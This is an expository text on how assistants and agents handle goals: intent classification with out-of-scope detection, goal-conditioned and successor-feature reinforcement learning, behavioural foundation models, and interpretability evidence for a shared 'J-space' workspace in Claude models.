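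These figures leave out how a request relates one function to another. "An hour before my first meeting", "after my last meeting" and "unless my first meeting is online" all use the same calendar and the same alarm but relate them differently. An assistant's maker could reasonably decide to cover only the most popular combinations, which would satisfy many users but wouldn't help someone whose request depends on a particular timetable, commute or family.

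Designers sometimes treat a combination of requests as its own command. ATIS, a 1990 collection of questions about flights, has a separate label for questions that ask about both a flight and its fare. Its standard list has 26 labels, called intents, but four of them have no examples in the training data.

Amazon reduced the work by defining general actions, such as "add", and specifying which properties an object must have for an action to apply to it. "Add" worked with any object that could go in a collection, so developers didn't need separate training data for shopping lists, playlists and so on. This helps with pairing actions and objects, but it doesn't enable the assistant to look up a meeting, do a subtraction and use the result as an alarm time.

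### Recognising that no command fits

An assistant also needs to notice when a request isn't on its list. Researchers call such a request out of scope. A typical intent classifier gives each intent *i* a score *s*ᵢ and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

*P*(*i*) = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*s*ⱼ), summing over all intents *j*

The probabilities assigned to the intents always add up to 1, even if every intent is wrong. *ZeroPoint* (Marín, 2026) gives the example of an alarm request with three unsuitable intents, each of which gets a probability of about 0.33.

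Rejecting any request whose highest probability is low would work in that example, but it can miss a request that fits every command badly if one command fits less badly than the others. The formula depends only on the differences between the scores, so scores of 5, 1 and 1 give the first intent a probability of 96%, and so do scores of −5, −9 and −9. Ordinary training doesn't set an absolute level below which a score counts as a bad fit.

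Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) built a benchmark to measure the problem in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*. They collected 22,500 requests for 150 intents, from transferring money to asking for a joke, and 1,200 that matched none of them, such as "how are my sports teams doing". When they asked people to write requests outside the list, only about 69% of the results were outside it.

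Researchers tested three ways to detect requests that match none of an assistant's 150 intents. The first adds "none of these" as a 151st intent, with its own training examples. The second rejects a request when the classifier's probability for its top intent falls below a threshold. The third uses one classifier to decide whether a request matches any of the 150 intents and a second to choose the intent. BERT, a language model the researchers trained further for this task, was the most accurate classifier on requests that did match one.

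Rodrigues and Vas (2026) used the same benchmark in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*. They compared RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT that they also trained on the task, with Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model given only the list of intents and the option to answer "out of scope".

| System | Year of test | Correct intent for known requests | Out-of-scope requests recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
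| BERT, extra intent with 100 examples | 2019 | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| BERT, extra intent with 250 examples | 2019 | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| BERT, probability threshold | 2019 | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| BERT, separate classifier first | 2019 | 94.4% | 46.5% |
| Rasa (an open-source toolkit), extra intent with 250 examples | 2019 | 90.9% | 66.0% |
| RoBERTa, extra intent with 250 examples | 2026 | 96.0% | 58.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no training examples | 2026 | 89.2% | 85.6% |

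Haiku was much better than RoBERTa at recognising requests outside the list, but it also rejected more requests that the list covered. The published scores imply that about 16% of the requests Haiku rejected were covered, compared with about 2% for RoBERTa. Larson and colleagues considered a wrong rejection the lesser problem, since the person can try again.

Assistants seem to get worse at recognising requests outside their list as the list grows. Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method*, put a small model in front of the classifier to reject any request that is too unlike the training sentences. It outperformed the other methods they tested, but every method's out-of-scope score fell as the number of known intents grew. Part of the decline may come from the test itself, because treating more intents as known leaves fewer unknown requests to find. Arora, Jain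 and Merugu (2024), in *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs*, found that the language models of that time also recognised out-of-scope requests less well when the list had more intents or each intent covered a broader range of requests.

More recent models are very good at recognising when no option fits, if the difference is clear. Marín tested six Claude 5.5 and GPT-6 models on everyday requests and support tickets, with no correct option in half the cases. On the everyday requests, they chose the correct option or correctly chose none in 89 to 94% of cases. In one ticket test, Marín created the cases without a correct option by removing the ticket's own queue from the list, which left several similar ones. The models were right in only 16 to 21% of these cases overall. Choosing the queue was hard even when the correct one was present, so the low figure doesn't only reflect failures to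 recognise that nothing fits. But when the correct queue was missing, the GPT-6 models chose a wrong one with a stated confidence of at least 90% in 53 to 66% of cases, compared with under 5% for the Claude models.

"Wake me an hour before my first meeting" is more like the tickets example than like a question about sports teams, because it closely resembles a command the assistant has.

### The case for a fixed list

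Designers had good reasons to accept these limits. When an assistant can only choose from a fixed list of actions, its makers can examine every possible action in advance. The assistant can still choose the wrong action or call the wrong person, but a request for an alarm can't delete a photo if no intent on the list deletes photos.

A fixed list is also easy to test. One component of Alexa's software compiles a developer's sample phrases into exact patterns, which guarantees that Alexa recognises all of them. Amazon says developers can begin testing within seconds of starting a build, and the full build takes up to a minute. When a request fails, an engineer can check the transcript, the intent and the slots separately to find the step that went wrong.

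A small classifier can also be faster. In Rodrigues and Vas's measurements, RoBERTa took 2.4 milliseconds per request on a local machine, while Haiku typically took 981 milliseconds over the internet. RoBERTa was also more accurate on ATIS, at 95.9% compared with 84.1%, although part of the difference came from the awkward combined labels. A small classifier can therefore be the better choice when the command list is short and stable and there are plenty of examples.

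Small classifiers can also run on a phone, so requests don't have to leave it. In *Selection Is Retrieval, Abstention Is Not*, Lee (2026) built an on-device router for 70 actions in Korean and English. Searching the list worked well enough for choosing an action, but the search always returned a best match, so Lee used a small neural network to decide whether any action applied. The system kept 376 requests on the device and misrouted 9 of the 150 it should have passed on.

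Other designs send only the difficult requests to a language model. Zaera, Popa and colleagues tested this on 6,492 real requests to a commercial assistant with 42 intents (*Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, 2025). A fast classifier handled the requests it could classify with high confidence. For the rest, a language model chose between the classifier's top three intents and "out of scope". This worked about as well as sending every request to the language model. With further training, the language model recognised 70% of out-of-scope requests, up from 40%, but about half of its rejections were still wrong.

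The small classifier's advantages disappear when the list changes. Rodrigues and Vas split the 150 intents into two imaginary apps with 75 each and trained RoBERTa on the first. It scored 96.8% on that app and 0% on the second, because it could not output the new labels. Haiku scored about 94% on both without retraining, since each app's list was part of its input. But Haiku could still only choose from the list it received, and someone still had to write an intent for waking a person an hour before a meeting.

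## Making the goal an input instead of a fixed part of the system

A game-playing agent can become more flexible if it receives its goal as an input, much as Claude Haiku received each app's list of commands. DQN learns values *Q*(*s*, *a*) that have its objective built in, so nobody can ask an agent trained to win at Pong to keep the rally going instead. A goal-conditioned agent learns *Q*(*s*, *a*, *g*), where *g* describes the desired outcome, so the same network can give the same action a different value when *g* changes.

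### One value function for many goals

Schaul, Horgan and colleagues tested this idea in small mazes in *Universal Value Function Approximators* (2015). In the simplest version, a goal is a cell of the maze, and the agent gets a reward of 1 only for entering it. With a discount *γ* of 0.9, a cell one step from the goal has a value of 1, a cell two steps away 0.9, and a cell five steps away about 0.66.

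The researchers arranged known values in a table with a row for each state and a column for each goal. They looked for a short list of numbers for every row and column, so that the dot product of a row's list and a column's list (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) gives the value in that cell. One neural network learned to produce the row lists from the states, and another learned to produce the column lists from the goals. Training was about ten times faster than learning the values directly.

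The networks can also fill in parts of the table they weren't trained on. After training with half the cells of a maze as goals, they gave useful values for the other half. In a harder test, the training goals lay in three of four rooms, and the agent could then reach goals in the fourth. However, the fourth room's cells had appeared in training as places where the agent might be, just never as goals.

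### Turning a failed attempt into a success

An agent with many possible goals will often miss the one it was given. If it is rewarded only for reaching that goal, it learns almost nothing from the failed attempts. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) give the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. A person can learn from the miss that the same shot would have been perfect if the net had been further to the right.

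"Hindsight Experience Replay" stores each attempt with its original goal, then stores it again with a goal that the attempt did reach. Suppose an agent faces four switches, all off (0000), and has to turn them all on (1111). It receives a reward of -1 for every step that doesn't produce the goal. The agent flips the first switch, then the third, and runs out of time at 1010. The method stores this attempt once with 1111 as the goal and again with 1010 as the goal.

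| Step | Switches afterwards | Reward if the goal is 1111 | Reward if the goal is 1010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the first switch | 1000 | −1 | −1 |
| Flip the third switch | 1010 | −1 | 0 |

The relabelled copy is a valid example of how to reach 1010 because the goal affects which switch the agent flips, but not what flipping it does. The method needs a learning algorithm, such as Q-learning, that can learn from actions chosen for a different goal.

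DQN alone could learn this puzzle with up to 13 switches, but with relabelling it could handle 50, which have more than a quadrillion possible settings. Andrychowicz and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to push a box to a chosen spot, hit a puck so it slid to a spot beyond the arm's reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. The standard algorithm they used solved none of these tasks without relabelling and nearly mastered all three with it. On a physical robot, the lifting policy succeeded in two of five trials. After the team retrained it with small random errors added to the measured positions, it succeeded in all five.

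Training on many goals was faster than training on one, even when the researchers cared about only one. Training on many goals probably also protects against the mistake in CoinRun, where the agent could ignore the coin. After relabelling, the same steps count as a success for one goal and a failure for another, so an agent that ignored *g* would predict its rewards badly.

*Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) lists two assumptions behind this method. Success must be all or nothing, and the program needs a known rule for working out which goal a state achieves. For the robot arm, the rule is to take the object's position, so its goals are points in space. Someone can ask the arm to move the box 20 centimetres further left, but not to put it down gently.

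### Successor features

People often want a compromise between several things instead of one particular end state. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, handle such preferences by writing the reward for each step as a weighted sum:

*r* = **φ** · **w**

Here **φ** is a list of features of the step, such as the minutes it takes, and **w** gives the weight of each feature. The value of an action is the expected discounted total of the rewards that follow if the agent then keeps to some policy *π*. Substituting the weighted sum for each reward gives

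*Q*(*s*, *a*) = E[*r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + …]

= E[**φ**₁ · **w** + *γ***φ**₂ · **w** + *γ*²**φ**₃ · **w** + …]

= E[**φ**₁ + *γ***φ**₂ + *γ*²**φ**₃ + …] · **w**

= **ψ**(*s*, *a*) · **w**

The weights are the same at every step, so they can be factored out of the sum, leaving the successor features **ψ**, the expected discounted totals of each feature. An agent can learn **ψ** much as DQN learns *Q*, using the features in place of the reward. When someone's preferences change, the agent multiplies the stored **ψ** by the new **w** to get the new values without relearning **ψ**.

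Suppose a driver has two known routes and no discounting applies. Route A takes 20 minutes, costs 3 euros in tolls and includes 1 kilometre of fine scenery. Route B takes 30 minutes, has no tolls and includes 6 kilometres of fine scenery.

| Route | **ψ** (minutes, tolls, scenery) | Value with **w** = (−1, −1, 0) | Value with **w** = (−1, −1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (20, 3, 1) | −23 | −20 |
| B | (30, 0, 6) | −30 | −12 |

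A driver who doesn't care about scenery should take route A, while one who would spend three extra minutes for each scenic kilometre should take route B. The choice switches when the weight on scenery passes 1.4.

A route planner can also serve both drivers by changing its edge weights, but it then has to search the map again. An agent with stored totals can skip that search, but it can compare only A and B. A third route might take 24 minutes, cost 1 euro and have 3 kilometres of scenery. With a scenery weight of 1.4, that route would score −20.8, which is better than the −21.6 that A and B both score, but an agent that has only the totals for A and B could not choose it.

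### Generalised policy improvement

An agent can do better than picking one stored policy for the whole trip. With generalised policy improvement, it looks up the value of every available action under every stored policy, at every step, and takes the action with the highest value:

*π*(*s*) = the action *a* with the largest value of max **ψ**ᵢ(*s*, *a*) · **w**, over all stored policies *i*

Suppose routes A and B cross in a town halfway, and the driver uses the weights (−1, −1, 3).

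| Route | First half | Value | Second half | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (12, 3, 0) | −15 | (8, 0, 1) | −5 |
| B | (18, 0, 6) | 0 | (12, 0, 0) | −12 |

The agent sets out on B. When it reaches the town, the rest of A is worth −5 and the rest of B is worth −12, so it switches to A. The whole trip takes 26 minutes, costs nothing and passes 7 kilometres of scenery, for a value of −5, which is much better than either stored route.

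Barreto and colleagues proved that the combined policy is never worse than the best stored one, apart from errors in the estimated values. They also put a limit on how far it can fall short of the best possible policy. If all estimates are exact, the gap is at most

2/(1 − *γ*) × (size of the largest **φ**) × (distance from the new **w** to the nearest **w** the agent has already solved)

So an agent does well on a task if it has solved a similar one. But when *γ* is 0.99, the first factor is 200, so the guarantee is weak unless the tasks are very similar.

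In one experiment with the method, an agent crossed four rooms to a goal and picked up objects of three kinds on the way. The value of each kind changed every 20,000 steps, which made a new task each time, and the agent went through 250 tasks. Its average return was more than double that of an earlier method for reusing policies, which had roughly doubled the return of ordinary Q-learning. A version that learned its own features from the first 20 tasks also did well.

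A second experiment used a simulated two-jointed arm with 12 targets. The agent trained on four of them and also improved on the other eight. But its features were the distances to all 12 targets, so the designers had already specified which places might matter.

### Preferences that no feature records

Suppose the driver is delivering a wedding cake and wants a smooth road. Two streets take the same time, cost the same and are equally scenic, but one has cobbles. Every choice of **w** gives them the same value, because no feature describes the surface.

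Barreto and colleagues point out that the weighted sum can in principle represent any reward, since one of the features can be the desired reward itself. This helps only if someone knows the desired reward before the agent learns **ψ**. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extends the performance guarantees to rewards that no weighting of the features matches exactly, but those guarantees don't help an agent tell the two streets apart.

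Estimating **w** from examples could even mislead the agent. If most of the cobbled streets in the examples are also scenic, the best fit gives scenery a negative weight, and the agent would then avoid a smooth road along the coast.

The method also assumes that only the preferences change. If roadworks add ten minutes to route A, its stored total of 20 minutes is wrong, and the agent has to relearn **ψ** before the comparison is reliable. Contraction hierarchies have a similar problem with shortcuts computed before the roadworks began.

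### Options, or skills with a beginning and an end

The driver's agent switched routes in the town, but it could have switched at any junction. Reusing a whole skill is often more convenient. In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) define an option as a skill with three parts: the states in which it can start, a policy to follow, and a rule giving the probability of stopping in each state. A robot's option for opening doors might be available whenever there is a door, with a policy of reaching for the knob and turning it, and stop once the door is open. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an ordinary action is an option that lasts one step, so an agent can choose among both skills and single actions.

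Sutton and colleagues demonstrated this on a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. The agent could move one cell at a time, though a third of its moves went in a wrong direction. It also had eight options, each taking it from anywhere in a room to one of that room's two exits.

When the goal was in a hallway, each round of planning with single moves extended the correct values one cell further from the goal. Planning with the hallway options extended them a room at a time, and after two rounds the agent had an optimal plan from every cell.

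The researchers then moved the goal to the middle of a room and kept the options unchanged. The hallway options alone could never fully solve this task, because each one stops in a hallway. When the agent could also make single moves, the options worked well again, and it had nearly correct values everywhere by the fourth round. Agents that learned by trial and error with only the hallway options did worse in the long run, because they found the goal only by chance while moving between hallways.

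The same skills therefore served two goals, but the second goal also required single moves. Whoever designs the options decides where each one stops, and poorly chosen options can be worse than having none. Sutton and colleagues cite work in which extra options slowed planning.

### Agents trained before anyone sets a task

Barreto and colleagues' agents learned their policies from a series of tasks. Researchers in zero-shot reinforcement learning try to do without those tasks. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) describes the resulting agent, called a behavioural foundation model. It trains without rewards, on records of what happens in one fixed environment. When it is later given a reward function from a broad family, it immediately produces an approximately optimal policy.

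Most of these methods build on successor features. During training, a neural network learns a list of features **φ**(*s*) for each state. The program also generates many task vectors **z**, which serve as the weights **w**, and treats **φ**(*s*) · **z** as the reward for each task. A single policy network takes the state and **z** as input and learns to earn high reward on all the tasks.

When a person later has a task in mind, they supply a sample of states with their rewards. The program finds the **z** that minimises

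Σ (*r*(*s*) − **φ**(*s*) · **z**)², summed over the sample

and runs the policy with that **z**. Nothing in the networks changes.

Forward-backward representations, a well-known version, learn features and predictions together. One network produces **F**(*s*, *a*, **z**) and another produces **B**(*s′*). Training adjusts them so that their dot product reflects how much discounted time the agent will spend in state *s′* after taking action *a* in state *s*. The value of an action is then **F** · **z**. To reach a particular state, the program sets **z** to **B** of that state. To maximize a reward function *r*, it sets **z** to the average of *r*(*s*)**B**(*s*) over the sample.

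*BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used this method to train a policy in simulation, then ran it on a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. The training data included 40 recordings of human movement, each several minutes long. Without retraining, the policy could imitate a recorded movement, take up a given pose or optimize a reward function.

Making the policy suitable for a real robot lowered its scores on the reward tasks. An idealised version, with complete information and no random disturbances, averaged 299.3 in simulation. The deployable version averaged 221.9 with disturbances, and 207.3 in a different simulator. With movements and poses from another collection, its error in reaching poses rose by about a third, although it followed whole movements slightly more accurately.

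The standard methods also assume that the agent observes the full state, as *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) notes. The G1 doesn't, so Li and colleagues gave its policy a history of recent readings and actions. *Physical AI* (2026) describes another way to build such controllers, by hiding different parts of a recorded movement during training so that one controller learns to follow several kinds of incomplete command.

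### Scores from late 2026

*Sparse-TD-JEPA* (Nakshbandi, An and Du, 2026) compares nine methods on 65 simulated tasks. Twenty involve controlling simple bodies such as a two-legged walker. The other 45 come from OGBench, where a four-legged robot crosses mazes and a robot arm moves objects or solves puzzles. The table shows four methods' success rates on some of the OGBench tasks. HILP arranges its features so that the distance between two states reflects how long it takes to get from one to the other, and TD-JEPA learns by predicting the features of future states.

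| OGBench tasks | Forward-backward | HILP | TD-JEPA | Sparse-TD-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, navigation | 73.0% | 83.6% | 70.4% | 85.4% |
| Large maze, joining parts of recorded journeys | 49.8% | 12.2% | 40.6% | 55.6% |
| Medium maze, exploration | 51.6% | 2.0% | 20.2% | 26.6% |
| Puzzle | 4.8% | 2.8% | 15.6% | 22.0% |
| Moving one cube | 49.6% | 74.2% | 34.2% | 46.0% |
| Moving two cubes | 2.6% | 20.0% | 3.6% | 6.4% |
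| Average of all 45 tasks | 39.0% | 38.0% | 38.0% | 48.4% |

On the 20 control tasks, the new method raised TD-JEPA's average score from 661 to 714. It had the highest average in nine of the 13 groups of tasks, but even the best method failed four times in five on tasks with two cubes.

The improvement came from one extra line of code. In many tasks, fewer than 1% of states give a reward, and fitting **z** to so few successes gives some weight to irrelevant features. The extra line encourages the network to describe each state with a few strong features. With this change, the estimated reward in the mazes peaked at the goal instead of being high across most of the room. On the puzzle, the estimated reward was not reliably related to the distance from the goal in either version.

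Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, changed how the program chooses **z** without changing the trained networks. Ordinary fitting reduces the overall error in the estimated rewards, so the many ordinary states can outweigh the few excellent ones. Their method also pushes the estimated rewards of good and bad states apart. It improved performance on 18 of 20 control tasks and 42 of 45 tasks with a simulated humanoid. In the medium maze, TD-JEPA's navigation success rose from 63.1% to 83.2%, so the trained policies could evidently do more than they had with the usual choice of **z**.

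It didn't help on every task. The forward-backward method's score fell from 51.5% to 45.7% on the task of joining journeys in the large maze. The two studies also report different scores for unmodified TD-JEPA on the same navigation task (70.4% and 63.1%), so their gains are hard to compare.

In very small environments, researchers can calculate the best possible policy and measure how close an agent gets to it. *SUAF* (2026) measures how much of the gap between the data-gathering policy and the best policy each method closes. On a task called "center", TD-JEPA closed 99% of the gap, the forward-backward method 90%, and an older method based on the layout of the environment essentially none. The approach can therefore work in small environments, despite its low scores on OGBench, but good features are much harder to learn in a larger environment.

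### Goals outside the available range

A driver who sets three weights is using a control that the designer provided, so this is a grade-two change even though the weights can take infinitely many values. Behavioural foundation models are harder to grade, because nobody decided what their features should mean and the G1 can adopt a pose that its developers never thought of. By Chollet's standard, which discounts anything the developer foresaw, adopting such a pose deserves more credit than ticking "avoid tolls".

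The training process still limits which goals the features can express. Tu and colleagues note that performance suffers when a new reward is not a weighted sum of the learned features. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) states that some loss is unavoidable because a reward function can contain more information than a short vector can hold. The training is also not entirely independent of tasks. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the forward-backward method only "pseudo reward-free" because it needs task vectors during training.

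Adding features lets the task vector **w** express more goals. In the extreme case that Barreto and colleagues describe, every combination of state, action and next state has its own feature, so **w** can express any reward for a single step. A world with 10,000 states and four actions would need 400 million features. Even these features could not distinguish situations that the system represents as the same state. The G1's state describes the robot's own body, relative to where it is standing and facing. It has no entry for a cup, so no task vector can express "fetch the cup".

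Someone also has to express the goal in a form the system can use. Schaul and colleagues wrote that they would "side-step the thorny issue of where goals come from". Nakshbandi and colleagues described each task in their main experiments with a set of 10,000 states labelled with rewards. Such a set is easy to produce for a point in a maze and much harder for a pleasant drive. A language model could translate some requests in ordinary words, but only into goals the agent can represent.

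To serve the driver with the wedding cake, someone would have to collect data on road surfaces, add smoothness as a fourth feature and have the agent learn the total smoothness for every stored policy. After that, any driver could choose how much weight to give smoothness.

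## Making stored information readable by every part of the system

The route planner lacked the data that the driver with the wedding cake needed, but often a device already holds the right fact and the part that needs it can't read it. That was why a phone assistant couldn't set an alarm an hour before a meeting in the calendar. In *Two Cognitive Functions That Machines Still Lack*, the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene (2015) gives the example of an operating system that can find a person's location on a map in one window but can't use it to enter their address in tax software in another.

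Dehaene blames the way programmers divide software into apps, each with its own specialised knowledge. Connecting every pair of 20 apps directly would take 20 × 19 = 380 one-way connections. If each app could instead write to and read from a common store, 40 would be enough. Dehaene imagines a new kind of clipboard that would let any two programs share information without the user copying anything.

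### Global workspace theory and the fuel light

Dehaene's proposal comes from global workspace theory, an account of the brain that Bernard Baars put forward in 1988. In this theory, many specialised processes, such as those for vision, language and movement, run in parallel and mostly can't access each other's results. A limited-capacity workspace selects a piece of information, holds it for a while and sends it to all of them. A person who notices a written letter can then name it, copy it, remember it or act on it.

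*What is consciousness, and could machines have it?* (Dehaene, Lau and Kouider, 2017) applies the theory to a car that is running out of fuel. A warning light comes on, but the rest of the car carries on as before. The engine still receives fuel in the same way, and the car drives past petrol stations even if they are on its navigation map.

The proposal would add two capabilities to the car. Global availability would let every part of the car read the warning and help deal with it. Self-monitoring would give the car information about itself, such as its position, its fuel consumption and what its programs can do (such as locating petrol stations on its map). The car would also estimate how likely each program is to succeed, and update the estimate if a part failed.

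Suppose the car's gauge shows 5 litres and the car uses 10 litres per 100 kilometres, giving it a range of 50 kilometres. The map shows a petrol station 20 kilometres away and a cheaper one 45 kilometres away. With global availability, the navigation program can combine the fuel level with the map and choose the cheaper station. If it also has self-monitoring, the car has a record that its gauge sometimes reads a litre too high. The true range may be only 40 kilometres, so the nearer station is the better choice.

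People can have either ability without the other. Skilled typists slow down after a mistake even when they don't consciously notice it, so they monitor themselves without being able to report the result. A person with a false memory can recall and describe an event but can't accurately judge how reliable the memory is. A car with global availability alone would have a similar weakness, because every part of it would act on the faulty gauge reading.

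Engineers had already built similar software. In a blackboard system, programs post information where other programs can read it. But in 2017, Dehaene and colleagues still considered it difficult to put many processes in one system and coordinate them flexibly.

### Looking for a shared format inside a language model

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, reported that such models develop something comparable during training (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, studying how it uses information, and took no position on subjective experience.

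A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of layers. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score for each token that could come next. In the middle layers, the list combines many kinds of information, and nobody can tell what it contains just by looking at the numbers.

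The Jacobian lens translates a list from the middle of the network into words. It is based on a simple measurement. If one number in the list rose slightly, which tokens would the model become more likely to produce, now or later in the text? A Jacobian is a table of such effects, with an entry for every pair of input and output numbers. If *h*(*l*, *t*) is the list at layer *l* and token *t*, the table for layer *l* is

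*J*ₗ = E[∂*h*(final, *t′*) / ∂*h*(*l*, *t*)]

where E is the average over 1,000 passages of text, all tokens *t* in them, and all tokens *t′* from *t* onwards. In a single passage, a small change might favour a word for reasons peculiar to that passage. Averaging leaves the words that the change tends to favour in general.

To read a particular list *h*, the researchers compute

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J*ₗ*h*))

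Here norm rescales the numbers, *W* is the model's usual conversion from its final list to token scores, and softmax turns scores into probabilities, as it does in an intent classifier. The result ranks every token in the vocabulary, and the top few describe what the list contains.

The lens also gives each token its own direction in the residual stream, called its J-lens vector. The J-space consists of the combinations made by adding a small number of these vectors, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the residual stream. The lens gives readable results from about a third of the way through the network until shortly before the end. After that, it mostly shows the next token.

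Some of the words the lens lists appear in neither the question nor the answer. Given the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the middle layers contain "spider", although the model outputs only "8". For the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens shows 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers of Claude Opus 4.5.

### Replacing France with China

A word in the lens could be a by-product that no later step uses. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped one concept for another and let the model continue. In a simplified example, the list (5, 1, 7) gives the amounts of "France", "China" and everything else, and the swap changes it to (1, 5, 7). Real J-lens vectors overlap, so the program must first calculate how much of each concept the list contains, but it still leaves the rest of the list unchanged.

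The researchers made the same exchange in prompts about the capital, language and continent of France. The answers changed from Paris to Beijing, from French to Chinese and from Europe to Asia. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the work, adds that a question about the currency produced "Yuan". It also explains that these results are evidence of sharing, because if the model kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, changing one copy would have affected at most one answer. So the model's "France", unlike the facts in MYCIN's rules, isn't tied to a single procedure.

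A broader test was less successful. It covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four functions for each, such as finding a country's capital. The researchers tried 12 exchanges for each of the 16 functions, making 192 trials. In 76 of them (40%), the right answer for the new concept became the model's top answer. When the researchers subtracted the old concept and added the new one at double strength, the number rose to 101 (53%).

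Countries worked best and number words worst, so the France example comes from the most favourable category. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that don't match the J-lens vectors for number words. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

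Exchanges also redirected multi-step reasoning. When "ant" replaced "spider", the model answered that the number of legs was 6. Across 50 questions with a similar hidden intermediate step, the exchange produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Exchanging the animals' vectors took effect about 17% earlier in the network than exchanging the answers directly, which suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then uses it to find the number. If the vector for "spider" simply contained a little of "8", so that exchanging the animals also exchanged the answers, both exchanges should have taken effect at the same depth.

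Most of what the model represents about a concept lies outside the J-space. In another experiment, the researchers measured the full representation of each hidden concept without using the lens and split it into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The part inside accounted for 10 to 15% of the variation, but swapping it changed 61% of the answers as intended. Swapping the rest changed 28%, which fell to 6% when the researchers held the J-space fixed. Later steps therefore seem to get the concept mainly from the small, shared part in the J-space.

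### A line count that becomes available on request

Text files often break every line at about the same width. To continue such a file, a model has to keep track of how many characters the current line contains. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages of this kind with three different tasks. They then repeated each task while replacing any number in the forties in the J-space with the corresponding number in the sixties. The results for one passage were:

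| Task | Numbers near the top of the lens | Normal result | Result after the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | None | Line break at about the right width | Line break at the same width |
| State the line length | At 20 tokens | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the line length in words | At more than 20 tokens | F, for "forty" | S, for "sixty" |

Ten other passages showed the same pattern. The model needs the count for all three tasks, but the count enters the J-space only when the model has to report it or use it in a new way. When the model is only continuing the text, the count is a bit like the car's fuel warning, which serves one purpose and is not available for anything else. Unlike the warning, the count can become available to the rest of the model when a question calls for it.

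A fact can also be in the J-space without affecting the task at hand. When the model read a passage in Spanish, the lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in every task. After the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model identified the passage as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it continued the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

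### What the model loses without the J-space

The researchers also tried ablating, or removing, the contents of the J-space. At every token, they deleted the ten most active J-lens vectors in a band of layers, except those for words the model was likely to say next.

Even with the widest band, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as before at answering multiple-choice questions, judging whether a text was positive or negative, and finding answers in a passage. But its accuracy on the questions with a hidden intermediate step fell almost to zero, and its summaries, translations, analogies and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Most next-word predictions in ordinary text changed little.

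The model's performance on school maths problems held up much better when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer immediately. Gurnee and colleagues think the written steps replace results that the model would otherwise have to keep in the J-space. If so, text can partly serve the same purpose as the J-space, since the model can reread its earlier words at every later step.

No clear boundary separates tasks that need the J-space from tasks that don't. According to Anthropic's summary, recalling simple facts doesn't involve it. Yet in the full study, ablating it badly reduced scores on TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, while scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions barely moved. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict whether an arbitrary task will need the J-space. They also suggest that "automatic" could be defined, for a language model, as not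 needing the J-space. The claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space would then be true by definition.

### An imperfect lens and an incomplete replication

The lens has vectors only for single tokens, so for "photosynthesis", which takes several, it shows just the fragment "phot". The researchers built a second lens for about 12,700 common words, including longer ones, and used the same technique to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven, which changed the composer's nationality in the answer from Russian to German. Neither lens shows how concepts fit together. A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't specify what has eight of what. At some points the top words make no sense to the researchers, who don't know whether they are noise or information they have failed to understand.

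*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and others, contains responses that Anthropic invited from outside researchers. In it, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind describes an attempt to repeat some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with downloadable weights. Tests with several languages and with spelling mistakes worked, and exchanging concepts had a weak effect on what the model said it was thinking of. Tests with poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because Qwen is a weaker model or because of errors in the attempt.

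Nanda's results for questions with a hidden step were also less convincing than Anthropic's. Swapping the final answers always worked better than swapping the intermediate concepts, so the test gave no clear evidence that Qwen used those concepts to reach its answers. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy, and still finds the original evidence for a shared store persuasive.

### Differences from the brain

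In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) welcome the findings but list several differences between the J-space and the workspace in their theory.

| | Workspace in the brain | J-space |
|---|---|---|
| **Entry** | All or nothing once a signal passes a threshold | Similar in tests with ambiguous words, but not yet fully demonstrated |
| **Capacity** | One item at a time, with three or four in working memory | About 25 active vectors, perhaps representing six separate ideas |
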